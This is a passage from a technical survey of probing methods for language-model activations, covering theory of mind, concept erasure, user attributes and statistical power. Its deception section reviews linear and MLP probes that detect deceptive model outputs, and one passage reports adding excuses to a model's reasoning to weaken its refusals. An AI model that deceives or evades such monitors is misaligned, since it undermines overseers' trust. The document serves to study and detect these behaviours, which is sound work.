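Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. They tested the last two steps by copying the final token's activation from a second story into the original one. In their example, the correct answer was "coffee", the second drink, in the original story and "tea", the first drink, in the second story. When they copied the activation after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the original story and the wrong answer for both stories. So the activation at those layers must have carried the drink's position rather than its name. Each test used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, and the effect was consistent across them.

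At layer 45, a probe on the final token should fail to predict the name of the drink if names and positions are independent in the data, even though the model is about to give the right answer. A probe for whether it is the first or second drink should succeed there. At the end of the story, before the question, no single activation has to contain "Carla believes the cup holds coffee", because the model can still work out the answer later.

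Mistral may not have retrieved Noor's belief for the same reason. The prompt contained a story and a statement about a pitcher, but no question about what Noor thought. Prakash and colleagues also found lookbacks on BigToM stories, but their models had between 14 and 405 billion parameters, so a model with 7 billion may not work the same way. A fairer test would add a question about Noor's belief to the prompt and then probe the final token. Even then, researchers would have to separate the belief from the answer the model is about to give, for example by varying which option comes first.

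Lookbacks can also make an intervention fail. When a story states that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model creates another marker at that sentence and uses it later to update what Bob believes. Replacing the sentence's activations in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer, as did replacing the question's activations after layer 31. In the layers between, only replacing both together worked, because the model has to match a marker at the sentence with a copy at the question. A researcher who edited only one place in those layers could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use information about who can see whom.

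### Frustration and deference in PoolBench

*PoolBench*, the benchmark of ways to merge activations, is a single-author preprint by Ayushi Agarwal. Its 17 concepts include some that concern emotions and attitudes. It flags a concept as nonlinear if the MLP's AUC exceeds the linear probe's by at least 0.03. The linear scores below come from averaging the activations of all tokens in a passage, as the preprint did for this comparison:

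| Concept | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | Flagged on Llama and Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustration | 0.874 | 0.877 | 0.887 | yes |
| Deference | 0.889 | 0.899 | 0.929 | yes |
| Film review sentiment | 0.878 | 0.922 | 0.959 | yes |
| Toxicity | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.887 | yes |
| Depression | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | no |
| Legal formality | 0.424 | 0.426 | 0.413 | yes |
| Negation density | 0.426 | 0.472 | 0.447 | yes |
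| Hedging | 0.416 | 0.426 | 0.408 | no |
| Conditionality | 0.416 | 0.421 | 0.406 | no |

Frustration and deference look like good candidates for a partly nonlinear encoding, but the preprint reports the gaps inconsistently. It flags legal formality and negation density, and a flag requires a gap of at least +0.03, yet it also lists both among concepts with gaps between −0.008 and −0.18. The main text reports that five concepts fail on Mistral, while the appendix reports that Mistral passes all six. The appendix plots the gap for each concept but doesn't print the values. The only exact figure for a single concept is +0.027 for sentiment on Mistral, which would put the MLP at about 0.986.

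The flag may have marked any large gap, positive or negative. In that case, the flags on frustration and deference could mean that the MLP did worse. Until the author publishes the numbers, the flags are very weak evidence of nonlinear encoding.

*PoolBench* describes the scores for concepts such as hedging as near chance, but an AUC of 0.41 on 1,400 balanced examples is well below chance, which suggests a problem with the data. For these concepts, *PoolBench* made each negative example by rewriting a positive one without the relevant words. If one version is in the training set and the other is in the test set, scores can fall below chance, as they did for Marks's statements about cities. An MLP memorises more easily, so it should do even worse, which would explain the negative gaps.

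*PoolBench* concludes prematurely that the models don't represent these concepts in a usable form at the chosen layer. For conditionality on Gemma, the AUC was 0.421 when activations were averaged over all tokens but 0.811 when they were averaged over only the last four. The activations therefore contained something that distinguished the two classes, although it may have been a trace of the rewriting near the end of the passage.

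The frustration examples are also rewritten passages, so the same problem may have lowered both probes' scores and distorted the gap between them. Keeping both passages of each pair in the same portion of the data would fix this. The deference examples don't have this problem because they come from a dataset of polite and impolite texts. But their label describes the tone of a message, which a probe can detect even if the model doesn't represent what the writer feels.

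The perfect scores for depression also call for caution. The positive and negative examples came from two different collections of Reddit posts, so the probes may have detected which collection a post came from rather than depression.

### Emotions and intentions

Most recent work on emotions uses linear probes, and they usually succeed. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) found that linear probes for emotion stopped getting more accurate after about layer 10. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained logistic probes at 29 levels of a model with two penalties. One pushes most of the probe's weights to zero, and the other spreads the weight over many activation values, so comparing them shows whether a few values are enough to identify an emotion. Because both probes are linear, the comparison can't reveal a nonlinear encoding.

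Success on emotions is less surprising than success on false beliefs, because single words such as "furious" often indicate the emotion. But some emotions depend on how an event relates to what a person wants. If Anna is watching a match between Red and Blue, she is pleased when "Red won" and "Anna supports Red" are both true or both false. Noor's belief has the same structure. A probe trained on ordinary emotional text could do well on that text but fail on a balanced set of such stories, and its failure wouldn't show that the model can't infer how Anna feels.

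*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) tests for intentions with better controls. Its linear probes predict what a user wants from a message, such as a blunt evaluation or recognition. They read the activation at a token in a closing passage that is identical for both intentions, so the token can't reveal the answer. On Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, before any training to follow instructions, the probe was 99% accurate on phrasings it hadn't seen, while a classifier that used only the words in the message performed at chance.

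The probe might still have detected that one kind of message contained an explicit instruction such as "be blunt". But it also worked when both kinds contained an instruction and only the instruction's content differed. This is good evidence that the models carry the meaning of the request forward to later tokens in a linearly readable form. It is weaker evidence of a general concept of intention, because a probe could succeed by grouping instructions with similar meanings.

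### Deception

Lying has the same structure as false belief. Suppose a model has the right answer to a yes-or-no question. It lies if it answers yes when the right answer is no, or no when the right answer is yes. A linear probe can't detect this from the model's answer and the right answer alone, so it has to rely on something else, such as a direction for deception itself or a difference in wording.

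Linear probes for mental states often succeed. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used them to detect whether arguments generated by Llama and Qwen models were deceptive. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% for models with more than 7 billion, and above 90% for versions trained to reason. Boxo and colleagues also repeatedly removed the direction they had found and searched for another, which revealed between 20 and nearly 100 directions that carried information about deception. With so many directions, removing only one is a poor test of whether a model uses the concept.

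The probe's failure on the smallest models is hard to interpret. These models may lack the concept, encode it nonlinearly, or write deceptive arguments so badly that the label no longer matches what the model is doing. An MLP probe would help distinguish the first two explanations, and checking the arguments by hand would help test the third.

Two newer papers include nonlinear probes. One of them, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), trains an MLP with 256 hidden units alongside a logistic probe on Gemma 3 models. It treats the MLP as an upper bound on the linear signal, although an overfitted MLP can score lower than a linear probe. The paper also compares its probes with a classifier that sees only the text, and tests them on answers in eight styles, including pirate and Shakespearean. These comparisons help show whether a probe detects deception or just the way a model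 words it.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests whether detecting deception requires more expressive probes, using a range from linear probes to ones that allow limited interactions between features. One of its intermediate probes uses two directions to separate a statement's truth from whether the statement is negated. Another probe reads the activation at the end of a follow-up exchange, which consists of the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the prefilled answer "No". If models retrieve some information only when a question calls for it, as Llama does with beliefs, the follow-up question could make deception linearly readable where a probe on the original response fails.

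*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses linear and MLP probes on a model's activations, taken before it starts to answer, to predict whether it will solve a problem. The two kinds of probe were about equally good in most settings. But for GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort, the MLP had an AUC of 0.76 and the linear probe 0.64. The paper suggests that reasoning moves the signal into a nonlinear form.

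That explanation is doubtful, because the probes read activations from before the reasoning begins. High effort may instead change which problems the model solves, so that success depends on a combination of features such as the problem's topic and length. An MLP could compute that combination itself. The linear probe also had no constant term, which doesn't directly affect how it ranks examples but can lead training to a worse direction. Adding the constant and then training the MLP on topic, length and difficulty alone would show how much of the gap is left to explain.

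## Probing for gender, identity and other attributes of persons

Linear probes can usually predict gender from a model's activations. Researchers who want to stop a classifier from using gender, for instance when it screens job applicants, have therefore developed concept erasure methods. These edit the activations until no linear probe can predict the concept, while changing everything else as little as possible. Because gender was easy to decode before the edit, these experiments are a good test of how much a failed linear probe can miss.

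### Removing gender one direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). A linear probe with weights w uses only the part of the activation that lies along w, so removing that part makes the probe useless:

h ← h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

After one gender direction is removed from the activations, a new probe can often find gender along another. INLP therefore trains a probe on the edited activations, removes its direction as well, and repeats this until new probes do no better than guessing.

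Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe word embeddings. They took the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" and the 7,500 furthest towards "she" along the difference between those two words' vectors, and added 7,500 neutral words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male from female words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. An MLP with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, but a probe with an RBF kernel was at chance. Anyone who tried only the linear and RBF probes would have wrongly concluded that the gender information was gone.

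### Equal averages are enough to stop a linear probe

A logistic probe learns nothing when both classes have the same average activation, as in the band and the bullseye. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove the converse, that the averages must be equal if no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. Making the average activations for women and men equal is therefore enough to erase all the gender information that a linear probe could learn.

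Let δ be the difference between those two averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. For a yes-or-no concept, the LEACE edit is then

r(h) = h − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

This removes a single direction. It changes the activations the least, in mean squared distance, of all linear edits that make the averages equal.

Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's activations for a large collection of short biographies labelled by gender and profession. The accuracy of logistic probes for gender fell to chance, while accuracy on profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. *Null It Out* had applied INLP with 300 linear classifiers to nearly the same data, and accuracy on profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection based on the class averages hid gender in GloVe from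 linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The many directions that INLP removes are therefore poor evidence that gender is spread over many dimensions.

### Why protection against one kernel doesn't carry over

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, extended erasure to kernel probes. A kernel probe is a linear probe on a longer list of features computed from the activation, such as squares and products. The researchers removed a gender direction from that longer list and trained an MLP to convert the result back into an ordinary vector. Before the edit, every kernel they tried could read gender in GloVe with more than 99% accuracy. Afterwards, the average accuracies were:

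| Kernel used for erasure | Same kernel and settings | Polynomial probe | RBF probe | Linear probe | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 96% | 54% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 96% | 55% | 97% |
| RBF | 69% | 98% | 96% | 59% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 96% | 61% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 98% | 93% | 65% | 97% |

Erasure could fail even against a probe with the same type of kernel if the kernel settings were different. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a polynomial probe with the same settings was 59% accurate on average, but one with different settings was 98% accurate.

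For example, suppose that on some axis z, half of the men are at −1 and half at +1. Three quarters of the women are at 0, one eighth at −2 and one eighth at +2.

| Average of | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| z | 0 | 0 |
| z² | 1 | 1 |
| z⁴ | 1 | 4 |

A logistic probe that receives z and z² learns nothing, because each has the same average for men and women. Adding z⁴ lets the probe separate the groups perfectly, since 4z² − z⁴ is 3 for every man and 0 for every woman. A polynomial kernel of degree 4 would therefore succeed where one of degree 2 would fail.

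In theory, the RBF kernel doesn't have this weakness. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) relies on the fact that two groups have the same average RBF features only if their distributions are identical, in which case no probe of any kind could tell them apart. But erasure on a finite sample only approximates this. In the table, an RBF probe with the same settings still scored 69% after RBF erasure.

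So "no probe found it" covers only the probes and settings the researcher tried. In the same experiments, the sigmoid probe scored 49% regardless of the kernel used for erasure, even when a linear probe reached 65%. A nonlinear probe can be weaker than a linear one, and counting its failure alongside the linear probe's would have made the case for absence look stronger than it was. Belrose and colleagues point out that in the worst case, activations could encode a concept cryptographically, and no practical probe could decode it.

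### The cost of stopping an MLP

Newer methods also try to prevent nonlinear probes from recovering gender. Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, first applies a version of LEACE, then looks for a projection that makes the average RBF features of the groups as similar as possible. They found that without the first step, the projection could leave strong linear traces.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an autoencoder instead. An encoder turns the activation into a new vector, and a decoder reconstructs the activation from that vector and the gender label. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on any statistical dependence between the new vector and gender. The decoder receives the gender separately, so the vector doesn't need to carry it. The table shows results for BERT's activations on the biographies:

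| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

LEOPARD discarded 618 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations to bring an MLP probe close to chance at predicting gender, whereas LEACE needs to remove only one to stop a logistic probe. The autoencoder's higher accuracy on profession suggests that much of what LEOPARD discarded had no necessary connection with gender.

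Which method looks better also depends on the measure. Probes predicted gender with 58.8% accuracy after FaRM, an older method, and 55.9% after LEOPARD, so LEOPARD hid gender better by that measure. But FaRM did better by description length, because a probe needed 237,000 bits to encode the gender labels after FaRM and only 192,000 after LEOPARD.

### Where the recovered gender comes from

Kernel probes can still predict gender from the embeddings after linear erasure, and *Kernelized Concept Erasure* takes this as concrete evidence that the embeddings encode gender nonlinearly. However, linear erasure can itself turn a linear encoding into a nonlinear one.

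Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, g and p. The first is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and the second is +1 for a nurse and −1 for a surgeon. Half of the people are nurses, 80% of the nurses are women and 80% of the surgeons are men. Since g and p have a correlation of 0.6, LEACE sets the first number to 0 and replaces the second with p − 0.6g:

| Person | Share of people | g | p | Number left after LEACE |
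|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | 40% | +1 | +1 | 0.4 |
| Man, nurse | 10% | −1 | +1 | 1.6 |
| Woman, surgeon | 10% | +1 | −1 | −1.6 |
| Man, surgeon | 40% | −1 | −1 | −0.4 |

Women and men now both average 0, so a logistic probe for gender learns nothing. But the four values all differ, so an MLP can recover everyone's gender from them. In this example, the network had stored gender in a separate direction, and the nonlinear form came entirely from the edit. Another linear method wouldn't help, because any linear edit that equalises the averages leaves either this combination of g and p or nothing.

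A threshold at 0 still predicts gender with 80% accuracy, because the sign of the remaining number gives the person's profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related point that a linear score can still be informative, as measured by AUC, when the averages are equal. Here the AUC is 0.64.

Gender also remains linearly readable among the nurses alone, where women are at 0.4 and men at 1.6. *Null It Out* warned that a dataset can be protected as a whole while a subgroup such as nurses is not. The LEACE results on biographies fit this pattern. Belrose and colleagues measured how differently a profession classifier treated women and men in the same profession. This gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure, but retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised it to 0.158.

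Other information that merely correlates with gender probably explains much of the rest. In the GloVe experiments, a word counted as male or female according to its position along the he–she direction, so the label was linear by definition. Once INLP has removed that direction, an MLP has to rely on other properties, such as the word's topic. Ravfogel and colleagues found that the correlation between a profession's original lean towards "he" or "she" and the leanings of its nearest neighbours was 0.852 before erasure and 0.734 afterwards, so words that had leaned the same way mostly stayed close together.

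The biographies also contain explicit words such as "she" and "his", so the 99.4% is unsurprising. The race labels in a common Twitter dataset describe a tweet's dialect, not how its author identifies. An MLP that predicted these labels with 88.0% accuracy may have detected only the dialect.

To help separate these explanations, a researcher could run a control: add an artificial yes-or-no feature to the activations along its own direction, with the same correlation to profession as gender, and erase it with LEACE. If an MLP then recovers the artificial feature about as well as it recovers gender, there is no sign that the network itself encoded gender nonlinearly.

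### What a model records about its user

Researchers have also probed for attributes of a language model's users, who often don't state them. Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained linear probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B to predict a user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They used 2,400 to 4,500 synthetic conversations per attribute. One set of probes read the activation after an added prompt about the user, and another read it at the end of the user's message.

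The probes that followed the added prompt were 94% to 98% accurate, and the others 91% to 96%. An MLP could hardly improve on that. But Garg trained a classifier on nothing except the words and short strings of letters in the conversations, and it did about as well:

| Attribute | Probe after the added prompt | Classifier on wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
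| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% |

Garg concludes that the accuracies can't establish whether the model has a representation of its user. A better test would use conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained linear probes on users' introductions to predict the same kinds of attribute, and gave each probe an extra class for "no information". The extra class is useful because a probe without it has to pick a gender even when the model has no basis for one. The paper also found that OLMo and Llama sometimes miscalculate a child's year of birth and so classify the child as a teenager. A probe whose labels are users' true ages would then seem to fail even if it decoded the model's estimate perfectly.

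Attributes are much harder to read from conversations with real users. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma and Llama models for two datasets of such conversations. In some of the later layers, the probes beat both random guessing and always giving the most common answer, except when predicting education from Gemma on the PRISM dataset.

In the paper, Kimi K2.6, a much more capable model, also judged users from their conversations. For education, its F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and misses) was 33.0, while random guessing would score 33.3. The conversations may therefore reveal too little about education. That would make missing information a more likely explanation for Gemma's failed probe than a nonlinear encoding, although an MLP probe on the same activations would test this more directly.

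### Political views and traits

Lee and colleagues list several traits and attitudes that researchers have found along linear directions. These include political perspective (liberal or conservative) in three 7-billion-parameter models, and pessimism, persuasion and sycophancy in Qwen 2.5 7B and LLaMA-2-13B. Pessimism is the closest to a personality trait on the list. These entries show that a linear method worked, but not whether an MLP would have found more.

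The same word can also refer to different features. Lee and colleagues note that one study of gender looked at pairs such as "king" and "queen", and another at gender bias in sentences about a nurse. Anyone probing for "gender" in a conversation has to specify whether they mean the gender of a word, a character, the user or the persona that the model is playing. A probe for one of these can fail while a probe for another succeeds.

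One form of sycophancy has the structure of XOR, as lying does. A model that agrees with whatever the user believes gives liberal answers to liberal users and conservative answers to conservative ones, so this sycophancy consists in a match between the answer and the user's politics. A successful linear probe may therefore have detected flattering language rather than the match.

Simai and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear edits for toxicity in Qwen2.5-7B. Their nonlinear edit, which uses a decoder to rebuild an activation with a different label, lowered the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.163 to 0.074. A linear edit that matches the averages and covariances of the two classes lowered it to 0.078 and kept the text about as close to the prompt. With stronger steering, the nonlinear edit reduced toxicity no more than the linear one did, but its text was more fluent. Nonlinearity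 therefore seems to add fairly little in reducing toxicity.

### Relations between two people

A relation can be harder to probe than an attribute, but it depends on the relation. Suppose an activation encodes the attributes of two people, Anna and Ben, along separate directions:

| Relation | What the probe has to compute | Can a linear probe read it from the attributes? |
|---|---|---|
| Anna is older than Ben | the sign of the difference in age | yes |
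| Anna and Ben are both women | AND | yes |
| Anna and Ben support the same one of two parties | XOR with the answers reversed | no |
| Anna and Ben are at most five years apart in age | a band around a difference of zero | no |

Other relations, such as whether Anna employs Ben, don't follow from each person's separate attributes. A model may store such a relation at an earlier token until a question requires it, as Llama does with beliefs. A probe at the wrong token would then fail, whether linear or nonlinear.

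The evidence on whether models encode relations linearly is mixed. Lee and colleagues report that researchers found linear directions in LLaMA-2-7B for the relation between a country and its capital but not for the relation between a part and its whole. Their list includes no relation between two people, and none of the studies of personal attributes above compares linear and nonlinear probes on such a relation. A good first test would be to probe for whether two people support the same party, using stories balanced so that neither person's party alone predicts the answer. If only a quadratic probe succeeded, the researcher would still have to probe for each person's party separately, because the quadratic probe could have combined the two itself.

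## When a concept may be reported as absent

No single check can show that a network lacks a concept, because each leaves several possible explanations for a failed linear probe. Together, the checks usually favour one of four explanations: the information is missing, the network has the concept's ingredients but hasn't combined them, it encodes the concept nonlinearly, or the test is faulty.

### From results to a verdict

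The table below matches patterns of results to these explanations. "Gain" means that a probe on the full activation outperforms a probe on the ingredients alone. An intervention is "specific" if it changes only the outputs that depend on the concept. A dash means that the result doesn't affect the verdict or that the test isn't possible.

| Row | Linear probe | Relabelled linear probe | Nonlinear probe, with controls | Ingredient test | Intervention | Behaviour | Most likely explanation | Confidence |
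|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails | succeeds | – | – | – | – | faulty test | high |
| 2 | fails | fails | succeeds | no gain | not specific | fails | uncombined ingredients | moderate |
| 3 | fails | fails | succeeds | no gain | not specific | succeeds | faulty test, because the network combines the ingredients at a later layer or token | moderate |
| 4 | fails | fails | succeeds | – | specific | succeeds | nonlinear encoding | high |
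| 5 | fails | fails | succeeds | gain | not specific | – | nonlinear encoding, or an ingredient missing from the list | low |
| 6 | fails | fails | fails | – | – | succeeds | faulty test, or an encoding that none of the probes can read | moderate |
| 7 | fails | fails | fails | – | – | fails | missing information | moderate if the same pipeline detects known and planted concepts, otherwise none |

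The confidence ratings are judgements, not calculated probabilities. Row 1 applies only if the new label still expresses the concept. The "mine" and "yours" labels in Othello did, but the label for Noor's belief did not when it was restricted to the stories in which she sees the swap.

Only row 7, where every entry is a failure, supports a claim that information is missing. Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that a probe can't prove absence wherever it gives different activations the same output. Another probe adds to the evidence only if it distinguishes activations that none of the earlier probes could. A quadratic probe can do this after a linear probe has failed.

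### How weak a signal the test could have missed

Suppose a linear probe classifies 52% of 600 balanced test items correctly. The standard error is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 600), or about 2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 52% ± 4 points. The result is compatible with guessing, but also with a true accuracy of 56%. Narrowing the interval to ±1 point would take about 9,600 items. If the 600 items were ten sentences from each of 60 stories, the interval could be as wide as ±13 points.

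The share of items that express the concept at all matters too. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, trained probes for gender, race, religion and age on six language models. When every sentence named the group, the probes separated the groups almost perfectly. Hai and Li then mixed in neutral sentences with random labels. If a share α of the texts clearly shows the group and the rest carry no sign of it, the highest AUC that any probe can reach is about

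½ + α(2 − α)/2

In this model, the limit on a probe's performance is 0.755 when 30% of the texts are informative and 0.56 when 6% are. The limit applies to nonlinear probes too, so an MLP that fails on such data adds no evidence that the concept is absent.

An AUC of 0.56 is about the weakest signal that 600 items can reliably detect. When a probe's scores are unrelated to the labels, the standard error of the AUC is

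√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12n₁n₀)]

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of "yes" and "no" items. For 300 of each, this is 0.024. To have an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5% level, the true AUC has to be about 2.49 standard errors above 0.5, which gives 0.559. If fewer than about 6% of the texts express the concept, even the best possible probe will therefore often look as if it were guessing. Hai and Li recommend calling such an audit "underpowered" rather than calling the model unbiased.

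They also give a shorter formula for the smallest detectable share, which for the same test is

α ≈ 2.05 × 2.49 / (s√n)

In this formula, n is the number of test items, and s is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in units of the spread within each group. The formula is accurate only when s is small. With 600 items and s = 8.3, the lowest value that Hai and Li report for a language model, it gives 2.5%, but the correct figure is 6%. Detecting a concept that appears in 2.5% of the texts would take about 3,400 items.

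Repeating cross-validation on the same examples doesn't solve the problem. When Hai and Li treated five reshuffles of one dataset as independent tests, they got false alarms in 22% to 37% of runs on pure noise, instead of the intended 5%.

### Known and planted concepts

A narrow confidence interval doesn't show that the probe could have found the concept if it had been there. One way to check is to run the same pipeline on a second concept that the network certainly represents. This second concept should be about as common in the data as the first and, if possible, have the same logical form. Reading the tense of a verb with 99% accuracy is weak evidence that the pipeline would find an XOR.

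*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a method that failed this check. The method measured how much of a given direction lies within a set of moral directions. At the token where OLMo-3-7B-Instruct decides whether to refuse a request, held-out moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47. Random directions scored up to 0.557 at the 95th percentile, so a low score there could not show that a direction was unrelated to morality. The activations at that token vary mainly along about 15 directions, which makes directions hard to tell apart.

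Sensitivity can also change from layer to layer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a method for detecting whether a direction matters to a model's prediction of a concept. As a positive control, the researchers removed directions that should matter by design. The method detected them 79% and 100% of the time at two layers of Pythia-160M, but 55% and 7% of the time at two layers of Pythia-410M. The 7% is a poor measure of the method's sensitivity because the control failed at that layer, where removing the direction usually had the opposite of the intended effect.

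Planting an artificial concept gives the researcher control over its strength. For a linear signal, one can change each saved activation to

h ← h + βyv

where y is +1 or −1 at random, v is a random direction of length 1 and β is the strength. To test a nonlinear probe, one can plant a sign flip instead:

h ← h + βysv

Here s is +1 or −1, depending on another balanced feature that a linear probe can already read. A linear probe for y should stay near chance, but an MLP should succeed by multiplying by s. The researcher retrains every probe from scratch at several strengths β and finds the lowest one the pipeline detects in, say, 80% of runs.

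That threshold is useful only if one can compare it with real signals. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), a study of brain recordings and language models, also planted signals of graded strength, but notes that its 80% threshold is in the simulation's own units. With activations, one can express β as a fraction of a known feature's strength.

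Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, tested whether 15 measurements of a small transformer could match saved copies from different training runs that would respond alike to a change in training. The measurements improved the matching by 16.1%, but 30% of placebo runs did at least as well. To check the test's sensitivity, Truong planted linear signals and converted the units so that their strength could be compared with that of the real signal. Detection became reliable at a strength of 0.710, while the real signal measured 0.092, so the test could have missed a real effect of that size.

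Truong concludes that insensitivity is an unlikely explanation for the null result. This holds only for linear signals at or above the threshold. The test would probably have missed a real signal of the measured size, which was almost eight times weaker than the threshold.

Planted signals test only the probe, not whether the prompts lead the network to compute the concept. To test that, a researcher can fine-tune a copy of the network until it clearly has the concept, then run the pipeline on the copy. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used models fine-tuned to hold one of five hidden concepts. Linear probes could tell these models apart even on unrelated text, although another tool for reading activations had blind spots. But activations from the same model could appear in both the training and test data, so the probes may have learned to recognise individual models instead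 of concepts.

### Behaviour and brief fine-tuning

Behavioural tests don't depend on the probes, so they can catch mistakes that all the probes share. If a model passes a carefully balanced test of a concept, researchers shouldn't report the concept as absent, whatever the probe results. Failing the test is weaker evidence of absence. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark on industrial machines, points out that a model may give a wrong answer because it lacks a concept or because it can't express what it represents. Mahran argues that behaviour alone can't establish absence unless the model cooperates, because a model that draws a distinction can always answer as if it didn't.

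Small samples make behavioural failures look more conclusive than they are. When Reblitz-Richardson added excuses for a harmful request to GPT-OSS-20B's own reasoning, none of seven refusals turned into compliance. By the rule of three, the upper 95% limit after zero successes in n trials is roughly 3/n, so the true rate could still be as high as about 43%. In a later test with stronger excuses, six of ten refusals changed.

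Brief fine-tuning can reveal knowledge that a model doesn't normally express. The researcher trains the model to answer questions about the concept and counts how many examples it needs. Since the training may itself create the concept, the researcher also needs a baseline, such as the count for an arbitrary combination of two features that are as easy to read as the concept's component features. If the model learns the real concept from far fewer examples, it had probably combined the component features before the training, but if it needs as many for both, it probably hadn't.

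### A timetable model and the concept of belief

Suppose that a company trains a model only on train timetables, platform changes and messages to dispatchers, and claims that it has no concept of belief. **All the numbers in this example are invented.**

An auditor writes stories in the model's vocabulary. In each story, a dispatcher reads that a train will leave from platform 3, but its departure then moves to platform 5. The dispatcher receives a message about the change in half of the stories. Each story ends with a statement that names one of the two platforms. The dispatcher believes the statement only when it is true and the dispatcher received the message, or when it is false and the dispatcher did not receive the message.

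The auditor trains the probes on 2,400 stories and tests them on 600 others. The company also trains a second model on the same data without the messages, so the auditor tests both:

| Test (invented results) | Trained with messages | Trained without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for the dispatcher's belief | 52% | 51% |
| Best linear probe at another layer or token | 53% | 52% |
| MLP probe for the dispatcher's belief | 94% | 51% |
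| Linear probe for "the statement is true" | 98% | 97% |
| Linear probe for "the dispatcher received the message" | 96% | 52% |
| MLP on the rounded answers of those two probes | 94% | 51% |
| Model predicts which platform the dispatcher will choose | 51% | 50% |

The auditor then goes through the rows of the verdict table.

1. Relabelling doesn't rescue the linear probe. Among stories in which the dispatcher received the message, a new probe scores 98%, but it only needs to read whether the statement is true. No other layer or token helps.
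2. This pattern fits the first model. Its MLP does no better than the two ingredients, and the model almost always predicts that the dispatcher will choose the train's actual platform. Edits that flip the MLP's answer change the model's answer to "Did the dispatcher receive the message?" in 70% of stories, but its prediction of the dispatcher's choice in only 5%.
3. If the first model combined the ingredients later, it should predict what a mistaken dispatcher will do. It does so in only 6% of the stories without a message.
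4. Nonlinear encoding would require an intervention that changes the dispatcher's predicted choice without changing the answer about the message. The edits did the opposite.
5. Adding the full activation to the ingredients raises the MLP's accuracy by 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.9. This is no sign of a gain, although a gain of about 2 points remains possible.
6. In the second model, every probe for belief fails. If it still predicted the dispatcher's choices, the auditor would suspect the probes, but it is correct only half the time.
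7. The second model therefore fits the pattern for missing information. The same pipeline reads "the train is late" with 97% accuracy, and its MLP detects a planted sign flip half as strong as that feature in 19 of 20 runs.

The fine-tuning results support both verdicts. The first model needs 250 examples to learn to predict the dispatcher's choice and 260 to learn an arbitrary XOR, so there is no sign that it had already combined the ingredients. The second model needs 5,000 examples to learn to predict the choice.

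The company's claim is reasonable for the first model if it means that the model doesn't compute beliefs. But anyone with access to the activations can work out the dispatcher's belief with 94% accuracy, so the model would fail Kumar and Garrabrant's stricter requirement of low mutual information. Even for the second model, the verdict covers only the tokens tested, because the activations at the words that mention the message must still differ between the two kinds of story.

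### What a published null rules out

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports error rates of 86.1% for a linear probe and 83.4% for an MLP, and claims that the MLP result rules out recovering the information nonlinearly. Its methods don't support that conclusion.

The study gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct pairs of statements and asked whether the first entailed or contradicted the second. The model answered "entailment" almost every time, so it labeled 99.7% of the entailments correctly but none of the 4,957 contradictions.

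The probes had to predict whether the model's answer was correct. For this model, that is nearly the same as predicting whether a pair is an entailment. The two kinds of pair use different templates, so a probe could succeed by recognising the template. For example, "Alice is married to Alice" is a contradiction, while "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob".

According to the note on the study's results, a linear probe trained on early layers had an error of 0.75% on those layers and 86.1% on late ones. So the early probe doesn't work on late layers, but this test doesn't show how well a linear probe trained on late layers would do.

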